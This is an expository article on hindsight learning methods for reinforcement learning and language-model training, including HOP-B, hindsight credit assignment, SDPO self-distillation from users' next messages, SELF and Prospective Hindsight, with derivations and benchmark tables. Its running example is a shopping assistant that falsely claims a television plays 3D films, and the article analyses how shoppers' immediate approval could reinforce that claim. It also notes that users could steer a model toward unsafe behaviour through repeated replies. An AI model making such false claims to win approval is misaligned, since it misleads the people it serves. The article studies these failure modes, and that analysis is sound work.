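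In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX that used a language model to generate hypotheses and score actions generally earned higher rewards than the same model did when it chose each move directly. The measure of difficulty isn't a lower bound, because it can be infinite when the comments name the best action and reveal nothing else about rewards, even though HELiX solves that task after one comment.

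### When hidden states come to light

The second kind of hindsight information is about the state of the world. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent never sees the state, only an observation that depends on it, so it has to choose its actions based on everything it has observed so far.

Learning can then take exponentially many episodes, as in the 20-step combination lock with two actions per step. The hidden state is whether success is still possible, and the agent's observations don't change when a wrong action makes success impossible. The agent may therefore have to try about a million action sequences.

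If someone reveals the hidden states after each episode, the agent can see at which step success became impossible. The other action must be the right one at that step. Each failure shows the agent the right action for at least one step, so the agent needs at most 21 episodes.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, prove that revealing the states removes the exponential barrier in general. During training, the agent acts on observations alone and sees the full sequence of hidden states when the episode ends. After training, it never sees them. The agent is compared with the best policy that also uses only observations.

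One example is a data centre, which has to assign a job to a server before anyone knows how long the job will run. The running time becomes known when the job finishes. Another example is a robot that will have only a cheap camera once deployed, but that engineers can track with better sensors or a simulator during training.

A learner that never sees the hidden states can't tell which observations belong to which states. Earlier guarantees therefore require the observations to reveal enough about the states, and they get worse as the observations become less informative. Lee and colleagues need no such condition, because their learner sees the states after each episode. Their algorithm, HOP-B, can therefore count how often each action leads from one state to another and how often each state produces each observation. It adds one bonus for rarely tried actions and another for rarely visited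 states, since it also has to learn which observations each state produces. It then plans the next episode with these estimates.

With $S$ hidden states, $Z$ possible observations, $A$ actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, HOP-B finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{SZH^5+SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. For the 20-step lock, with about 40 hidden states, the step number as the observation and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $2.6\times10^{11}$. That is far more than the million sequences that blind search would try, let alone the 21 episodes that are enough. Ignoring constants, the formula falls below the number of sequences only for locks with 47 or more steps. The theorem is evidence about how the difficulty grows, not about how many episodes a short task needs.

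Lee and colleagues also prove that any algorithm may need on the order of $SZ/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even if the agent sees each hidden state immediately during training. The trained policy will see only observations, so the learner has to find out what each observation implies, and seeing the states sooner doesn't make that easier in the worst case.

Their guarantee depends on several assumptions:

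- The learner knows the reward for every state and action, and the distribution of starting states.
- It has a planner that finds the best policy for any estimated POMDP. No efficient planner of this kind is known for the general case, although some special classes are easier.
- All hidden states of an episode come to light before the next one begins.

A second algorithm, HOP-V, handles state and observation spaces that are too large to enumerate. It requires low-rank transitions and suitable classes of candidate models. Its bound depends on the rank of the transitions and the size of the model classes, not on $S$ or $Z$.

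Assuming that the reward is known is the most important restriction for learning from people, since human feedback is usually needed because nobody can write the reward down. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) makes the same assumption, on the grounds that the reward is much easier to learn than the transitions and observations. That is reasonable if the learner can observe rewards, but less reasonable if it must infer them from comparisons.

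The television example meets this condition because its scoring rule is known. It doesn't meet the timing condition, because the assistant advises many other shoppers before the news about a sale arrives, and the theorem doesn't cover such a delay.

### Who could supply the information

The two formulations ask for very different things.

| | Hindsight instructions | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
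| What the learner finds out | An instruction that fits its response | The state at every step |
| What it must know already | Useful features of every response | The reward function |
| Likely source | A person or model that watches the response | Sensors, a simulator or later records |

People can often name a suitable instruction for a behaviour if it has a recognisable purpose. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), crowdworkers labelled 3,000 episodes from a robot that had learned by trial and error. The researchers kept only 1,600, dropping those where annotators answered that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing.

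Successful demonstrations are probably easier to describe. For *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022), people saw the first and last frames of 2,800 such episodes and wrote a command for each episode. Two people labeled each one, which produced 5,600 labels. But they couldn't tell from two frames whether the robot had knocked something over on the way.

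More recent work uses AI models as the teacher. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model names the task that a robot accomplished during training. A separate query checks the label, and if it returns "unsure", the episode earns little or no reward. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the run's observations support every factual claim in the goal and two model judges are both confident that the run achieves it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled runs to help build a collection of written advice for the agent, and reports that relabelling raised success rates on every benchmark tested.

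Such checks can catch a wrong label, but a response can still be bad when its label is correct. The conversation that sold Television C fits a request for the cheapest set. If the assistant trains on it as a good answer to that request, it will also learn to claim that C plays 3D films.

Hidden states are harder for people to supply. A shopper can report whether the television plays 3D films, but Lee and colleagues' learner needs the complete state at every step. In a conversation, the state includes what the shopper believed after each answer, because those beliefs affect the next question and the purchase. Shoppers may misremember these beliefs three weeks later, partly because of hindsight bias.

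Weaker assumptions about what is revealed may be more realistic. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) studies a learner that receives several observations afterwards instead of the states. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the agent can choose to measure the hidden state, although measuring may do harm later. With finitely many states, this option is enough to replace exponential growth with polynomial growth. A shop could similarly ask shoppers during the conversation what they believe about a set, at the risk of annoying them.

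If nobody can reveal or measure the state, a model could try to reconstruct it from the whole episode, including what happened later. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) proposes giving such reconstructions to the part of the learner that evaluates actions, while the part that acts still uses only what it can observe at the time. The paper leaves training a model to make these reconstructions to future work.

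## Using the user's next message to re-score an answer

Most users never rate a conversation, but many send another message, and a complaint or correction contains information about the previous answer. Several methods from 2026 learn from such messages without a score. They give a language model its own answer and the user's next message, then compute the probability the model now assigns to that answer. The idea comes from earlier work on credit assignment.

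### Credit through the observed return

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual question. Instead of predicting the return that follows an action, they estimate $h(a\mid s,z)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return was $z$. The advantage of the action is then

$$A^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right)Z\;\Big|\;s,a\right],$$

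where $Z$ is the return after $a$. The proof takes two steps. Bayes' rule gives $\pi(a\mid s)/h(a\mid s,z)=P(z\mid s)/P(z\mid s,a)$. Averaging $z$ times this ratio over the returns that follow $a$ gives

$$\sum_z P(z\mid s,a)\,z\,\frac{P(z\mid s)}{P(z\mid s,a)}=\sum_z z\,P(z\mid s)=V_\pi(s).$$

The average of $Z$ alone is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and the difference between the two is the advantage.

Suppose the assistant opens half of its conversations by asking about needs and the other half by recommending a set right away. The return is 1 in 80% of conversations that open with the question and 40% of the others, or 60% overall, and −1 in the rest. After a return of 1, the probability that the assistant asked is $0.4/0.6=2/3$, so the factor in brackets is $1-0.5/(2/3)=0.25$. After a return of −1, the probability is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, so the factor is −1. Over conversations that open with the question,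 the factor times the return averages $0.8\times0.25\times1+0.2\times(-1)\times(-1)=0.4$, which is the true advantage of asking.

The identity holds only if every return the policy can produce is also possible after the action in question. The earlier television example violates this condition, because only the false claim leads to a return of −1. If the assistant gives the false answer and the honest answer equally often, the formula gives the honest answer an advantage of 0.44 instead of 0.89.

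A learner can estimate $h$ by training a model to predict the action from the state and the return. A second version uses later states in place of the return, so one episode can update the estimates for every action. In small test problems, this second version learned quickly even when the agent rarely tried the best action. When most of the variation in the return was noise, the return-based version did no better than a standard method.

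The return in the formula is essential. Recommending at once makes a return of −1 more likely, so observing that return raises the probability that this action was taken from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives a log-ratio of $\log(0.75/0.5)\approx0.41$. A learner that used this log-ratio alone as its reward would reinforce the action for leading to a bad result. The newer methods, however, use a log-ratio without a return.

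### A second look at the same answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write $x$ for the conversation up to the user's latest request, $y$ for the model's answer and $o$ for the user's next message. Their *hindsight distribution* $\pi(y\mid x,o)$ comes from the same model with a longer prompt. The prompt adds $o$, describes it as a future user message and tells the model to use it "to guide your answer". The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes new probabilities for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the old one. The signal for token $y_i$ is

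$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The assistant replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the signal might look like this:

| Possible next token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Log-ratio |
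|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" at the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Comma after "YES" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| End of the answer after "YES" | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Training then makes the comma less likely and leaves "YES" alone. A thumbs-down for the whole answer couldn't separate the two.

The training loss adds up the divergence between the two distributions at each position:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\bigr).$$

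The hindsight distribution is a fixed target during each update. This method is called *self-distillation* because the model is its own teacher, and the algorithm is *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO). According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), an earlier version of SDPO used feedback such as error messages from code.

Kleine Buening and colleagues simplify the computation by using only the tokens that appear in the answer. They prove that this gives the same gradient on average as the full loss. However, they assume the user's reply is fixed, whereas a real reply depends on the answer.

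### Results on real conversations

The training data came from WildFeedback, a collection of real conversations selected for signs of user feedback. About 14,000 conversations contained a follow-up message, which gave about 50,000 combinations of context, answer and user reply. The answers came from two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models in training learned from other models' mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective.

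| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model as the judge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Apart from the first AlpacaEval result, the changes are small. On a random sample of unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers instead lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains can't come from copying those answers.

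A second set of experiments tested whether a model can adapt to one user's preferred style. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. It also served as the judge, using the same description of the user. The judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. These results therefore show adaptation only to a simulated user's taste.

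### What an exact posterior would teach

It is tempting to read $\pi(y\mid x,o)$ as a Bayesian posterior, the probability that the answer was $y$ given that the user replied with $o$. If it were exactly that, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\log p(o\mid x,y)-\log p(o\mid x).$$

The right-hand side measures how much more likely the reply is after this answer than on average. It shows how informative the reply is about which answer was given, but it doesn't measure whether the answer was good.

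Suppose the model gives a long answer to the question about water 60% of the time and a plain "YES" the other 40%. Users complain after 90% of the long answers and 5% of the short ones, which is 56% of all answers.

| Reply | Share of replies | Posterior for the long answer | Log-ratio, long | Log-ratio, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 56% | 96% | 0.47 | −2.42 |
| No complaint | 44% | 14% | −1.48 | 0.77 |

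A complaint is strong evidence that the answer was long, so an exact posterior would reward the long answer for provoking it.

Averaged over replies, the posterior is $0.56\times0.96+0.44\times0.14\approx0.60$, the original probability. This always happens, since

$$\sum_o p(o\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,o)=\pi(y\mid x).$$

The most common form of distillation minimizes the *forward* divergence, in which the teacher's distribution comes first. The optimal solution is the average of the teacher's distributions, so with an exact posterior, this training would leave the model unchanged.

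The effects don't cancel under the reverse divergence, which SDPO uses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution for a teacher that sees correct examples, and the same calculation works for replies. In the example, the share of long answers would rise from 60% to 74%, because this solution favours answers that get typical replies.

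The simplified version, which uses only the tokens the model produced, would push the other way. If we treat each answer as a single token, the average signal is $0.9\times0.47-0.1\times1.48\approx0.28$ for the long answer and 0.61 for the short one. The higher signal for the short answer looks right, but the averages would be the same if users complained about 10% of the long answers and 95% of the short ones, because with an exact posterior the signal doesn't depend on which reply is the complaint.

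### The paper's own analysis

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's latent reward. They assume that the hindsight distribution is an exact posterior and that users choose replies with probability $p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\exp(r(x,y,o))$. Averaged over replies, the log-ratio for the whole answer is then

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward and $Z(x,y)$ makes the reply probabilities add up to 1.

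The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because $Z$ depends on the answer. If one answer is worth 5 more to the user regardless of the reply, $r$ and $\log Z$ both rise by 5, so the signal stays the same. The expression is the divergence between the replies to this answer and replies in general, so it again measures only how distinctive the replies are.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this interpretation explicit in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*. They prove that, for an exact posterior, the token signals add up to the *pointwise mutual information* between answer and feedback, which is the right-hand side of the Bayes formula above. By this formula, pass-or-fail feedback rewards whatever made the observed result more likely, even when that result is a "fail".

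They also tested the assumption on multiple-choice questions by giving the model a hint that A, B, C or D was correct. If the model is Bayesian, its answer probabilities without a hint must be a weighted average of its probabilities under the four hints. Qwen3-8B passed this test on all 100 questions. But a model that repeats the letter in the hint would also pass, whatever it answers without one, because the test allows any weights. For the hint it followed most closely on each question, Qwen3-8B gave the suggested letter a median probability of 99.9%, so its passing is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning.

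### Why SDPO works anyway

The important departure from Bayes' rule is in the prompt, which tells the model to use the user's reply as guidance. The model therefore treats "I said YES or NO only" as an instruction for the answer it is about to score, which lowers the probability of a long answer. An exact posterior would raise that probability, because it would treat the complaint as evidence that the answer already given was long.

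Suppose the instructed model gives the long answer a probability of 3% after a complaint and leaves it at 60% otherwise. The average is now $0.56\times0.03+0.44\times0.60\approx0.28$, so even forward distillation would reduce long answers from 60% to 28%. This reduction gets smaller as complaints become rarer.

Examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues support this explanation. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" became much less likely. Under an exact posterior they should have become more likely, because people mostly ask for a more formal version after seeing an informal one. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the teacher different kinds of extra information about the same answers. Its results are also consistent with instruction following turning that information into corrections.

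SDPO therefore depends on the model's ability to infer from a message what the user is asking for, and on the user asking for something good. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated replies, and that the method itself has no way to distinguish these replies from honest ones.

### When the teacher has too much information

Extra information can also make the teacher a poor model for a student that lacks it. Suppose the table doesn't specify whether a set has some feature, and shoppers often report later whether it did. A teacher that sees such a report would confidently answer yes or no, and would almost never say that the table doesn't specify the feature. An assistant that imitates the teacher would learn to sound certain without having the report. *I-SDPO* (2026) makes the general point that privileged information can make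 a target more informative without making it the best policy.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *SD-Search*, which trains a model to answer questions by searching for documents. The teacher sees several attempts at the same question, each labelled as correct or incorrect. When it also saw the retrieved documents, they revealed the answer, and the student learned to search less. *SD-Search* therefore shows the teacher only the search queries and the labels, and keeps an ordinary reward for correct final answers. A small model trained this way averaged 42.8% exact matches across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best method that used only final rewards.

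Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, a paper from October, address a different weakness, which is that the teacher may make poor use of the feedback. Their method, SELF, trains an agent that uses software tools. After each action $a$ with history $h$, the environment returns feedback $f$, such as the output of a program. The loss has two parts:

$$\ell=\lambda_o\,\bigl[-\log p(f\mid h,a)\bigr]+\lambda_a\,\ell_{\text{distill}}.$$

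The first part, averaged over the tokens of $f$, trains the model to predict the feedback. The second is self-distillation, where the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model and is given $f$. Neither uses a reward.

With Qwen3-8B, SELF beat SDPO by 6.4 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark and by 10.7 on a benchmark of tasks across several apps. It also beat GRPO, a standard method that does use rewards, by 4.1 and 3.6 points. The evidence for SELF is experimental, and there is no guarantee that better prediction leads to better actions. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first part of the loss trains the model to estimate $p(o\mid x,y)$, which describes what will happen but not whether it is desirable. The teacher's response to the feedback still has to supply that judgment. The predictor is also a world model that shares its parameters with the policy, so its predictions could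 drift in the policy's favour, but training on real feedback limits this drift.

### Comparing the result with the agent's forecast

Two attempts can fail for the same reason even though the agent expected one failure and not the other. Methods that learn only from results treat them alike, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, also from October, call the "hindsight trap". Their remedy is to ask the model, before any feedback arrives, whether its action will succeed. The attempt is surprising if the model predicted success and failed, or predicted failure and succeeded. The model may also say that it is uncertain. The new loss is

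$$\ell_{\text{PH}}=(1+\alpha\,\xi)\,\ell_{\text{base}},$$

where $\xi$ is 1 for a surprising attempt and 0 for an unsurprising one. With the default $\alpha=1$, surprising attempts count double. The base method can be SDPO, GRPO or both.

Their first proposition splits the uncertainty about success $y$, given the state and the action, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a)=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a,c)\mid s,a\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[y\mid s,a,c]\mid s,a\bigr).$$

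The information $c$ is available only after the action. The first part is the variance that remains even when $c$ is known, and the second is the variance that knowing $c$ would remove. Suppose a recommendation of C succeeds exactly when the set plays 3D films, and there is a 40% chance that it does. The total variance is then $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. If $c$ includes whether the set plays 3D films, all of this variance belongs to the second part.

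This is the standard law of total variance, and it doesn't show that surprising attempts deserve more weight. A surprise can come from a bad forecast, missing information or luck. Suppose one answer succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and nothing else helps predict the outcome. The most accurate forecast is then success for the first answer and failure for the second. Counting surprises double gives the first answer an average score of $0.6-2\times0.4=-0.2$ and the second $2\times0.4-0.6=0.2$, so training would favour the worse answer. This might not happen if the model answered "uncertain" in such cases.

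The second formal result is an identity: the extra loss from surprising attempts equals the share of attempts that are surprising times their average loss. Training can reduce this product by improving the forecasts or merely by reducing the loss on surprising attempts. Zhang and colleagues say the argument is a motivation, not a guarantee of better forecasts.

They tested the method on science questions and tool use, with SDPO as the base. The *overconfidence rate*, measured late in training, is the share of failures among attempts the model predicted would succeed.

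| Extra weight on | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfidence | Tools: accuracy | Tools: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SDPO) | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Surprises, $\alpha=1$ | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

Weighting surprises clearly reduced overconfidence, but it improved accuracy no more than weighting random attempts did. On the science questions, weighting all failures reduced overconfidence almost as much.

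Capability improved more in conversations with a simulated user, where the average score rose from 54.0 to 69.3 with SDPO as the base method. The overconfidence rate can also be misleading. With GRPO and $\alpha=2$, it fell to 2.5%, the lowest for that base method, because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time.

### A reply that is itself a prediction

As with hindsight instructions, feedback that follows an answer may still come before the outcome. A user who complains about the format can see the problem on the screen, and an error message from a program is feedback about a real outcome. But a shopper who is told that Television C plays 3D films may reply "Great, I'll take it" within seconds, which is a foresight judgment, like the five-star rating at the checkout.

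SDPO would not correct the false claim and might reinforce it. A model trained to predict feedback would learn to predict thanks after such claims. If the reply counts as the result, there would also be no surprise under Prospective Hindsight, because the shopper was satisfied, as the assistant expected.

If the shopper writes again on day 22 that the set doesn't play 3D films, the same log-ratio could lower the probability of the claim. But SDPO pairs each answer only with the message that directly follows it, so to use the complaint, the shop would have to connect it to the second answer of a three-week-old conversation.
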